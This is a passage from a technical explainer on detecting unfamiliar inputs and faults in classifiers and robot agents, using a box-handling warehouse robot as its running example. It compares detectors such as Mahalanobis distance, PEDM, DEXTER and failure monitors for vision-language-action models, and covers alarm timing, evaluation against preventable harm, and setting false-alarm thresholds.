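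Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image were poor for others, which is the problem of choosing w without knowing F.

Scores based on the classifier's confidence have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which known class is right. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is less confident about them. Confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Adding a "something else" class helps mainly with anomalies like those in the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then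 assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters or mice.

A separate model of normal data avoids the classifier's blind spots, but a better model isn't always a better detector. In Li and colleagues' example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalous values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal values rates −2 and +2 as equally unusual and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, rates larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.92. It scores higher because its error happens to favour the side where the anomalies lie, which is useful only to someone who already knows where they are.

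### Red ink and black ink

What a detector misses also depends on which features the agent's network learned. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Clinicians sometimes mark the skin with ink, but the researchers trained the networks only on photographs without ink. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, although black looks less like skin. Lesions are reddish, and the detector detected marks better when they resembled lesions. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

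To check whether the resemblance was the cause, Anthony and colleagues tested networks trained to identify enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The heart appears bright in an X-ray, and the detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones, by about 6 percentage points of AUROC. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to find, by about 4 points.

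They then tested 40 detectors on the skin photographs, and most did worse when the ink or other marks differed in colour from the lesions. Detectors that read the network's internal features lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average, while those based on its confidence lost only 1.5. But many of the confidence-based detectors were poor at finding marks of any colour, so their smaller loss doesn't make them the better choice.

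The Mahalanobis formula may explain this. Suppose normal features have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A mark that moves the features by 10 in the first direction is 2 standard deviations from normal, while one that moves them by 2 in the second is 4 standard deviations away, so the larger change gets the lower score. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in the marks' colour tended to lie along the high-variance directions, though the correlation was moderate, at 0.47.

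The detectors missed black ink even though the classifier was not robust to it. Black ink cut the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and purple ink cut it by about 20. These drops matter because they mean that some of the marks the detectors tended to miss were also causing wrong diagnoses, so an alarm would have been useful. The correlation between lost accuracy and detection across ink colours matters less. It was only 0.39, and with just a handful of colours it is weak evidence by itself.

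Randomly changing the colours of the training images, a form of data augmentation, gave inconsistent results. For a detector that measures the distance to the nearest normal examples, strong variation narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink from about 15 points to 10. It widened the gap for a second detector, and for a third it made similar ink harder to find. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on normal images by 5.5 points.

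Removing the troublesome directions worked better. Using photographs that contained colour charts, the researchers identified the five directions in feature space that best separated similar from dissimilar colours. They then removed those directions from the features z of photographs with ink:

z′ = z − U Uᵀ z,

where the columns of U are the five directions. This is the thermometer calculation again, with U in the place of E. It noticeably reduced the gap for several detectors. The method needs examples of marks in different colours to find U, although what it learned from colour charts did carry over to ink.

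Five of the 40 detectors were external, meaning they didn't use the classifier's features. Three of these still lost 10 to 14 points on marks of dissimilar colours, perhaps because they were trained on the same photographs as the classifier. The other two used diffusion models, which learn to restore images from noise, and lost nothing on average. One of them, which compares the original and restored images pixel by pixel, was the only one of the 40 with no drop in any of the skin tests. But it was mediocre overall, with an AUROC of about 0.75 on the colour charts, where the best feature-based detectors exceeded 0.95. Giving a detector its own network therefore doesn't guarantee that it will detect what the agent misses.

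### One score for two purposes

Some builders train the classifier itself to react to unfamiliar images. They show it images from outside its classes and reward it for being unsure about them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that this creates a *sensitive-robust dilemma*: the better the classifier gets at doubting new kinds of object, the worse it tends to do on familiar objects in altered images. Their theorem is

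G(f) ≥ C − √2 · (E[L(f) − log K])^½ − 2D.

Here G(f) is the loss of classifier f on altered images of familiar objects, such as noisy photographs of cats. The detection loss, L(f), compares the classifier's prediction for an unfamiliar image with an even spread over all K classes, and E is the average over such images. L(f) reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier gives every class the same probability. As training pushes L(f) towards that minimum, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the lowest possible value of G(f) rises. D measures how differently the classifiers under consideration can behave on altered and unfamiliar images, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the type of classifier.

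The theorem covers detectors that use the probability of the most likely class as their score. It is informative only if D is small, which Zhang and colleagues consider realistic because some new objects closely resemble altered images of known ones. The theorem also limits only the loss, and a classifier can have a high loss and still be accurate. For example, one that always assigns 12% probability to the right class and just under 10% to each of nine others has a high loss but is right every time.

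The experiments suggest that accuracy often suffers too. These are some of the results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal images through.

| Training method | Accuracy on noisy images | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Entropy (rewards doubt about unfamiliar images) | 72.6% | 6.6% |
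| POEM (also trains on unfamiliar images) | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| DUL (separates two kinds of uncertainty) | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Li and colleagues found much the same when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to assign low confidence to unfamiliar images. Its accuracy on altered images fell by over 10%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, DUL, avoids the loss by using two numbers instead of one. The network's outputs describe a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Suppose the outputs for "cat" and "dog" are 90 and 10 for one image, and 9 and 1 for another. Both mean a 90% chance of a cat, but the second distribution is broader, which represents more uncertainty about the 90% figure. DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier on unfamiliar images to broaden this distribution, while a penalty keeps the average prediction where it was. The classifier then uses the average,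 and the detector uses the breadth.

DUL shares an entire network between the two tasks, so sharing a network can't be enough to cause the conflict. The conflict seems to arise when the same confidence score has to stay high for a noisy image of a cat and fall for a new kind of animal. Even then, a little training for detection may not reduce robustness. In a test of another method, the lightest training on unfamiliar images cut the share that went undetected from 20.6% to 14.7% without raising the error rate on noisy images. Heavier training reduced that share further but caused many more errors.

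DUL's advantage was much smaller on a harder task with 200 ImageNet classes, where it missed 49.1% of the unfamiliar images. The ordinary classifier missed 58.2%, or 51.6% when a different score was read from it. The competing methods lost little accuracy on noisy images in this test, but they detected only slightly more unfamiliar images than the ordinary classifier did. DUL also needs unfamiliar images for training. The unfamiliar images in the test came from different classes than those used in training, but a robot's makers would still have to guess which kinds to collect.

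### Teaching the detector what to ignore

A detector that reacts to every change in lighting is little use in a warehouse, so its builders have to make it robust as well. This can improve detection, though the dilemma might suggest otherwise.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) considers anomalies that appear against a familiar background. In its main example, a classifier is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which most of the waterbirds are on water. If the classifier relies on the background, it confidently labels a boat on a lake "waterbird", and a detector based on confidence misses the anomaly. Damp boxes on the usual conveyor belt pose the same problem.

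They fix this by weighting the training photographs so that the background no longer predicts the bird. With equal numbers of each kind of bird and 70% in their usual setting, each typical photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each unusual one gets 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Both settings then count equally. This raised the AUROC for spotting photographs without a bird from 82.1% to 86.9%. Five general-purpose methods for coping with new environments scored between 81.1% and 82.9%.

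For detectors that read features, Zhang and Ranganath also train the network to remove information about the background. They weight the photographs first because, if nearly every waterbird is on water, any feature that reveals the bird also reveals the background, and a network that must remove the background has to remove the bird too. Weighting breaks this link. They acknowledge that a perfect model of the normal features would spot the anomalies with or without the background. Removing it helps because real models are imperfect and do worse with irrelevant detail. Results didn't improve in every case, and builders have to know the nuisance factor in advance, although using the outer border of each photograph worked about as well as using a background label.

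Builders can also go too far. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with points (x₁, x₂, x₃), where x₃ is the environment. A point is normal if x₁ = x₂ and both lie between 0 and 1.

- A detector that keeps only x₁ ignores the environment, but it can't tell the normal point (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1).
- A detector that keeps all three numbers may raise an alarm whenever the environment changes.
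- A detector that keeps x₁ and x₂ ignores the environment and catches the anomaly.

To approach the third case with real images, they penalise a detector during training if its representations of normal examples differ between environments. In one test, detectors had to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. The penalty raised the AUROC at unfamiliar hospitals by 2% to 8%, and some detectors also improved under familiar conditions. But performance fell when the penalty was too strong, probably because the detectors became too invariant. The method also requires a record of which environment each example came from, which the box robot's makers could create by logging the lighting and supplier for every pick.

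Detectors used in factories show how much this matters. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Filter or Compensate*, trained detectors on images of flawless products and then altered the test images. Each figure is an AUROC:

| Detector | Unaltered | Brightness | Contrast | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 0.994 | 0.906 | 0.717 | 0.916 | 0.761 |
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.972 | 0.939 |
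| FiCo | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.950 |

SimpleNet was the best of the three on unaltered images and the worst on all the others, so a test on unaltered images alone would have favoured the wrong detector. FiCo, the paper's own method, compares two networks. The teacher keeps the general visual features it learned beforehand, and the student learns to reproduce those features for normal products only, so a large mismatch suggests a defect. But a change in brightness can also cause a mismatch if it alters the teacher's features and not the student's. FiCo adds small modules that put the brightness information back into the student's features, so that the change appears in both networks and cancels out in the comparison.

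This cancellation works best for modest changes. When FiCo was trained on photographs and tested on sketches, its AUROC was only 0.623. Without any special training, PatchCore did nearly as well as FiCo on most of the altered factory images, so the choice of detector can matter as much as the effort to make it robust.

### How much of the conflict is inherent

The conflict is unavoidable if an anomaly produces the same measurements as a change the designers allowed. If damp cardboard and dark cardboard look identical to the camera, no detector that uses only the image can report one and ignore the other. The designers have to add a sensor or change the tolerance table.

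The evidence suggests that much of the conflict between robustness and anomaly detection comes from design choices, such as reading features trained for another purpose or using one score for two purposes. DUL kept its accuracy on noisy images while detecting far more unfamiliar ones, and Zhang and Ranganath improved detection by making the classifier less sensitive to backgrounds. But these successes relied on advance knowledge in the form of sample anomalies, known nuisance factors or labelled environments. Since that knowledge is never complete, designers can reduce the conflict but shouldn't expect to eliminate it.

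No single score can detect every anomaly. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that if different inputs can receive the same score, some abnormal collections of inputs have exactly the same distribution of scores as normal ones. They recommend measuring several properties of an image at several stages of a diffusion model's processing, which also helps identify the type of change. The same argument applies to a list of scores if different inputs can share the whole list, so extra measurements shrink the blind spot but don't remove it.

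Jaziri and colleagues also give a good reason to combine the two options for the box robot's detector. An adversarial image looks almost normal in its pixels but produces unusual features inside a network, while a few black pixels are plainly abnormal in the image but hardly affect the features. The makers could run one detector on the raw camera image and pressure readings, trained on normal picks under all the lighting it should ignore, and a second on the policy's features. The second adds little computation and may catch inputs that look ordinary but cause the policy to make errors.

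Two detectors will also raise more false alarms than one, so the second is worth having only if it catches anomalies the first misses. The makers can check this by staging anomalies and counting how many each detector catches that the other misses. Anthony and colleagues' results suggest staging not only a torn cardboard flap but also things that look nothing like a box, such as a blue glove on the belt. The makers should also include damp cardboard, even if both detectors miss it in every image, because it may still become detectable over several lifts as the suction cup begins to slip.

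## Detecting changes while the agent acts

A robot's actions change what its sensors measure next, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. A detector for an agent therefore has more evidence to use than a detector for images, but some of that evidence appears only if the agent happens to take an action that reveals it, and some appears too late. For example, a detector cannot identify a slipping suction cup until the robot lifts something.

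### Actions produce the evidence

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) simulates a lunar lander whose engine control sometimes sticks and repeats an old command. Because the simulation was live, the unwanted thrust carried the craft to places it normally never visits, and the trained policy reacted to those places with further unusual actions. Editing a recording of a normal flight would have left the craft on its original course. In the live simulation, a detector that checked only for unusual positions and speeds could detect the fault well, but only through its consequences, so it could not tell that an engine was the cause.

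An agent's actions can also fail to produce any evidence of a change. If the box robot lifts only light boxes all morning, nothing will reveal that a motor has lost half its strength. When the robot later fails to lift a heavy box, the readings could mean either that the box is too heavy or that the motor is too weak. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in many crosswinds. When an engine fails, the agent treats the trouble as a strong crosswind and sends more fuel to the engines. An experienced pilot might instead swing the nose from side to side to find out what is wrong.

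Their agent runs experiments of this kind. It first finds the training environments that most resemble the present one, such as all those with heavy blocks. Then it searches for a sequence of actions whose results differ as much as possible between groups of these environments. If the present environment ends up in a group of its own, the agent concludes that something that was constant in training has changed. In one set of tests with a three-fingered robot, it detected every change in how often the sensors reported, without false alarms. It often missed small changes in gravity, although it learned a sensible way to test for them by letting its own body fall, since the speed of a fall doesn't depend on mass.

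Experiments take time and can cause the accident they are meant to prevent. The box robot could reasonably lift an unfamiliar box a centimetre before swinging it across the aisle, but a self-driving car shouldn't test its brakes in dense traffic. Most detectors only observe actions the agent would take anyway, so how well they work depends heavily on what they compare.

### Seven things to compare

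Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, list seven ways to measure how similar a new situation is to training. Applied to the box robot, they have roughly these strengths and weaknesses:

| What the detector compares | A change it could catch | A change it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | A box at the very edge of the belt | A heavy box, until the arm ends up somewhere unusual |
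| Trajectories | A lift that stalls and starts again | A fault that causes harm before the sequence is long enough to compare |
| Predicted and actual next states | A heavy box that rises more slowly than predicted | A camera that has shifted slightly and stays shifted |
| Context, such as estimated mass or friction | A 25 kg box | A fault in a property that nobody included |
| Meaning | A hand on the belt, in any light | A weak motor, which leaves the scene looking the same |
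| Expected reward | A torn suction cup, if the reward estimate falls | An open lid that doesn't affect the lift |
| The task | A robot that throws boxes instead of stacking them | A fault that leaves the robot doing the right task badly |

The last three are hard to use. Haider and colleagues know of no universal way to measure similarity of meaning. Without a reward signal, a detector has to rely on the agent's own estimate of future reward, which in CoinRun didn't respond to the coin. Comparing tasks mostly helps to explain unusual readings. For example, an arm that throws boxes passes through quite different states from one that stacks them, even when the warehouse is unchanged.

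Comparing trajectories requires a measure of the distance between them. Adding up the distances between their states gives poor results, because a path with the right shape in a slightly different place can score as less familiar than a nearby path with the wrong shape. In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) borrow a method from spelling correction, treating each state as a letter and counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. If a normal pick is "reach, grip, lift, move, release" and the box slips once, the sequence becomes "reach, grip, lift, grip, lift, move, release", which is two insertions away. The method needs neither rewards nor a model of the dynamics. But the sequence also varies by chance from one pick to the next, so the detector needs a baseline for how large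 the distances usually are.

### Predicting what should happen next

Many detectors for agents rely on prediction. They learn how the environment normally responds and raise the score when it responds differently. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built one in four steps:

1. *Learn the dynamics.* They ran a trained agent 10,000 times under normal conditions and trained five networks to predict the next observation from the earlier ones.
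2. *Predict.* Each network predicts one step ahead, treats its prediction as if it were a real observation, and repeats this until it reaches the step of interest. Because the future is partly random, each network makes eight such predictions, for a total of 40.
3. *Measure the error.* The detector takes the absolute difference between each prediction and what the sensors report.
4. *Score.* The anomaly score is the average of these differences.

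Suppose three predictions of how far a box will have risen by a certain moment are 10, 11 and 12 cm, but it has risen only 6 cm. The errors are 4, 5 and 6 cm, so the score is 5.

The designers also choose how far ahead to predict. Predicting further ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, because a drift too small to notice after one step adds up over twenty. But averaged over all eight kinds of anomaly, predicting 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead worked about equally well. Danesh and Fern say that predicting 20 steps ahead delays an alarm by at least 20 steps. That seems too pessimistic for a sudden change, since a detector that makes a new prediction at every step always has an older one to check.

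The best-known detector of this type is PEDM, which Haider and his coauthors proposed in 2023. It predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The action matters because a falling box is normal just after a robot releases it but abnormal while the robot is gripping it.

One-step prediction can miss a lasting shift after the first shifted reading. If a knock moves the box robot's camera by 1 cm, the first reading afterwards doesn't match the prediction. From then on, both the reading the detector predicts from and the reading it checks against are shifted, so the shift largely cancels out of the error. The robot may miss the centre of every box while the anomaly score stays low.

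### Windows of behaviour

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a detector, DEXTER, for faults that persist in this way. For each measurement, such as the height of the gripper, DEXTER takes the last ten values and calculates 794 statistics, including the maximum, the number of peaks and how closely each value resembles the one before. An *isolation forest* then scores how unusual these statistics are. It splits the training data at random values until each point is alone, on the principle that unusual points need fewer splits. DEXTER then averages the scores across measurements. An extended version, DEXTER+C, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal average, so many slightly high scores can together trigger an alarm.

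The tests used a deliberately subtle change. Random noise was present from the start, and the agent had learned to cope with it. At some point, each error began to resemble an earlier one, while the noise stayed the same size. In a test with medium sensor noise, where the agent balanced a pole on a cart, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and PEDM had 0.60. With the same running-total rule, DEXTER raised the alarm after an average of 13 steps and PEDM after 133. DEXTER did best in 17 of the 18 tests with noisy sensors.

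PEDM was much better than DEXTER at detecting large and sudden changes to the cart, such as a strong push. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 1.0, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER, and it needed one to three steps to detect them, while DEXTER needed at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

DEXTER is also slow to train. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window. The other is the similarity between its last value and the earlier ones,

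k = s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the last value and each earlier value, and s and σ are constants. Training took about 2 seconds instead of DEXTER's 20 minutes. On the tests with correlated noise, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the noise affected the sensors and from 0.70 to 0.79 when it affected the dynamics.

Neither statistic measures correlation over time, and Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why the two statistics detect it. A likely reason is that independent errors tend to cancel out within a window, while errors that resemble the ones before them push the average to one side. The gain doesn't extend to every kind of change. On 20 older tests, most of them with constant faults such as a heavier body or a steady force, DEEDEE beat DEXTER on 3, tied on 5 and did slightly or clearly worse on 12. DEEDEE also needs 100 extra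 episodes to choose σ.

### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on the simulated lander, with nine kinds of anomaly and 20 flights for each. The anomaly always began at step 166 of 500, so a detector had 334 steps to raise an alarm. If it never did, they recorded a delay of 334.

| Detector | What raises the score | Mean AUROC | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
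| PEDM | Errors in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over a window | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | States that are rare in normal flights | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several prediction models that disagree | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Inputs that a network reconstructs poorly | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 109 |
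| Lyapunov divergence | Similar flights that drift apart quickly | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | A running total of deviations | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM was the best at ranking anomalous steps above normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm. It was slow because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of normal flights. Anomalous steps often scored higher than normal steps at the same point in a flight without reaching that threshold. When every movement of the lander became larger than normal, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps, so it would have been the better choice for a real lander.

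The comparison also showed that one detector, Lyapunov divergence, mostly tracked how much of the flight had passed. It had an AUROC of 0.90 when the test compared steps after the anomaly began with steps before it. But its scores also rise towards the end of normal flights, where it distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The figures in the table avoid this problem by comparing step 300 of an anomalous flight with step 300 of a normal one.

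Noisy, missing or scrambled sensor readings were easy to detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for the best detector. Out-of-date readings were much harder to detect (0.70), because each one is a normal reading from a few moments earlier. The hardest anomaly to detect (0.64) changed how the lander moved only when the main engine fired. These results come from one simulated lander and one trained policy, so the ranking could easily change elsewhere. The eight detectors did not include DEXTER or DEEDEE, although the time-series detector works on a similar principle.

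### An arm, a heavy box and a deadline

None of these scores measures whether an alarm would have prevented damage. Haider and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. Its policy receives 25 numbers that describe the position and motion of the gripper and the box, but not the box's weight. Under normal conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. They then ran 100 episodes under each of five changes and counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table.

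| Change | Successful episodes | Dangerous episodes | Drops that stopping could prevent | Average warning needed (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box sliding at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

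The heavy box results show why success is a poor measure of safety. The arm failed in only 18 episodes but dropped the box dangerously in 30, so in at least 12 it dropped the box and still delivered it. Monitoring only the success rate would have missed those drops.

The last two columns come from rerunning each dangerous episode in the simulator from exactly the same starting conditions. The researchers let the arm run until one step before the drop and then switched to a *fallback*, the behaviour that takes over after an alarm. Here, the fallback was to stop moving the arm's joints and gripper. If the box still fell, they started again and switched one step earlier, repeating this until stopping prevented the drop. That step is the deadline for a useful alarm, and for the heavy box it came on average about 19 steps before the drop.

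They compared three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest normal state, one predicted sequences of states with a recurrent network, and the third was PEDM. By the usual test they were almost equally good, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. Then the researchers fixed a threshold that 99% of normal data would pass, and counted only alarms that came before the deadline. The detectors caught 52%, 55% and 65% of the drops, and had false alarm rates of 85%, 84% and 81%. These are PEDM's results for each change:

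| Change | AUROC | Drops caught in time | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

The results of the two evaluations differ mainly because they define a correct alarm differently. In the first, every step of a changed episode counts as anomalous, so an alarm about a sphere is correct even if the arm moves the sphere safely. In the second, the same alarm is false because there was no drop to prevent. PEDM nearly always detected the sphere, so it had an excellent AUROC in the first evaluation but a very high false alarm rate in the second.

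Timing accounts for much of the rest. AUROC counts a high score after the drop as much as one before it. Until the gripper touches the heavy box, all 25 numbers look normal, and the clearest sign of trouble may be the fall itself. PEDM caught more than three times as many heavy-box drops in time as either of the other detectors. Haider and colleagues attribute this to PEDM's model of the dynamics. The simple distance to the nearest normal state worked best for the box near the edge, whose starting position was already unusual.

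The second evaluation is somewhat too harsh. The published percentages are consistent with a count over all 198 drops, including 47 that stopping the arm could not have prevented. On that count, even a perfect detector would have averaged only about 84%. PEDM caught roughly 122 of the 151 preventable drops, or 81%. The false alarms also include warnings that most operators would want, since at least 34 of the 48 drop-free episodes with the large box ended in failure.

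The case with the box near the edge is a fairer test of whether a detector avoids needless alarms, because the arm usually handled it. The nearest-state detector still raised alarms in 86% of the episodes without a drop.

The experiment covers one task in one simulator, with exact measurements instead of camera images. Its deadlines depend on the do-nothing fallback, which freezes the arm and can't stop a box that is sliding by itself. A fallback that caught the box or lowered it gently might have prevented more drops and needed less warning. The search ended at the latest moment when stopping worked, so it didn't establish that stopping earlier would always work too.

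### Robots that follow instructions

Many vision-language-action models and other recent robot policies plan movements in *action chunks*, short sequences that overlap with the next plan, which gives a detector more to compare. If one plan passes to the left of a cup and the next passes to the right, the robot may hit the cup. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive plans agree. A robot that keeps planning to stay still would pass this check, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Sentinel needs only successful runs and a description of the task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps the consistency check but replaces the vision-language model with a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's last-layer features. This takes much less computation, but it may miss problems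 that the policy's features don't capture.

Other monitors learn from examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* trains its monitor on the part of each run just before the failure, which improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative at the same false alarm rate. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, so a warning about the box robot could come before the lift instead of during it.

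Researchers measure how early a monitor detects failures in different ways, and some of these measures are easy to misread. *Progress Probes P²* averages the detection time over only the failures that trigger an alarm, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures quickly can look faster than one that catches nearly all of them. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses labels that mark when each failure begins and, if the robot recovers, when it does, so every time step can be judged separately.

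Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, found a more serious problem. Most tests end a run when the robot succeeds but let a failing run continue until time runs out, so a monitor can do well just by waiting. To measure this, they built a detector that has no sensors. It only counts steps and raises the alarm once a run has lasted longer than successful runs usually do.

They compared this clock with FIPER, a monitor that combines two signals, unusual camera images and uncertainty about the next movements. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER 0.71, largely because FIPER raised alarms in more than half of the successful runs. With another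 robot policy and 816 new runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.50 to 0.97.

A late alarm can still save time, but it can't prevent a failure that has already happened, such as a dropped box. Li and colleagues found that penalizing late alarms in the score largely solves the problem, since the clock never did significantly better than FIPER by that measure. They also recommend comparing only runs that are still in progress at the same moment. A quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks where they could measure it, compared with 0.5 for chance.

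Even an early and accurate alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) extended simulation replay to two leading robot policies, with 128,340 replays. Each replay restored a saved moment from a run, then either continued or used a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, releases any object it is gripping, and backs away. With one policy, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which continuing had a reasonable chance of success. Adding the scripted recovery as an option raised this to 34, but in other conditions the recovery made success less likely.

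Stopping a run and starting again can lose more than it saves, because most runs succeed anyway, leaving few failures to cut short and many successes to interrupt by mistake. In one calculation, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the losses from resets exceeded the savings. Real monitors passed on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but passed on this calculation in none of 15. The calculation counts time and resets but not broken goods or injured people, so far more false alarms should be acceptable for a robot that could hurt someone.

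### Testing for harm averted in time

A good test should therefore score a detector on how much harm its alarms could prevent, and on how often it leaves harmless changes alone. This goes further than judging a monitor by the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues proposed, because an error matters more if it leads to damage and an alarm matters only if it comes early enough. For the box robot, the makers could proceed as follows:

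1. Stage changes from every column of the tolerance table, including many from the "ignore" column. A test that contains only dangerous changes can't reveal a detector that objects to everything.
2. Let each run finish without intervention in simulation, and record whether the robot damaged something, failed safely or succeeded.
3. For each harmful run, replay it with the real fallback to find the deadline. Try several earlier moments as well, in case stopping too soon also causes a drop.
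4. Count the share of preventable accidents that had an alarm before the deadline. List the unpreventable ones separately, since they call for a better fallback or a narrower limit, not a better detector.
5. Count the share of "ignore" runs that triggered any alarm at all. An alarm about a 25 kg box isn't a false one, even if the robot lifts it safely.
6. Run a simple clock and a detector that raises alarms at random through the same test. A detector that can't beat both hasn't shown that its sensors contribute anything.

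The makers should report the results for each change separately. PEDM averages 65%, but its results range from 29% for the sliding box to 98% for the large one, and the average would be different if the researchers had chosen five other changes.

Real robots can't repeat an accident exactly, so deadlines from a simulator need some margin. The makers can check a few of these deadlines with empty or padded boxes. Some changes the robot should report, such as an open lid, may never cause an accident during the lift. These need a deadline based on when somebody can still act. For the lid, that might be just before the next box goes on top.

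## Setting the alarm threshold

Counting the alarms that come before a deadline requires a threshold, and by setting it designers define a second time which changes count as small. The tolerance table may list boxes up to 10 kg as ones the box robot should ignore, but the robot's detector outputs a score rather than a weight. Some 8 kg boxes will trigger an alarm if the threshold is low, and some 15 kg boxes won't if it is high. In practice, the threshold determines which boxes the robot ignores, even where it conflicts with the table.

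### Ten checks a second

A common method is to record scores during normal work and set the threshold at the value that 99% of them fall below, as Haider and colleagues did for their robot arm. The remaining 1% still trigger false alarms, so a detector that checks ten times a second would raise one every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour.

Successive checks cover nearly the same scene, so the 360 false alarms would probably come in bursts. An operator might experience them as a few dozen separate alarms, which is still far too many. To limit false alarms to one per eight-hour shift, the threshold would have to exceed all but one in 288,000 normal scores. Estimating that threshold takes much more than eight hours of recordings, and they have to cover the changes in lighting and suppliers over an ordinary year.

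A percentile also defines small by how often something happens, so harmless purple boxes can easily land above the threshold if they are rare.

### When harm is rare

Now suppose that the detector makes one judgement per pick. One pick in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector raises an alarm on 95% of the harmful picks and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million picks, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
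|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. Catching every harmful pick would raise this only to 0.99%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. When harm is this rare, how likely an alarm is to be right depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

Operators who get many false alarms tend to stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. Here, more than 99% of alarms are false. Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive detector less useful. For example, if a detector catches 95% of harmful picks but operators respond to only 50% of its alarms, they deal with about 48% of harmful picks. With a higher threshold, the detector might catch only 80%, but if operators then respond to 90% of alarms, they deal with 72%. These response rates are invented, but makers could measure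 the real ones by staging a few faults.

### What each mistake costs

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having. The detector above raises about 105 false alarms for every harmful pick it catches, so it is worth running if a miss does more than 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. It meets that condition when a miss means a crushed hand and a false alarm means a ten-second stop.

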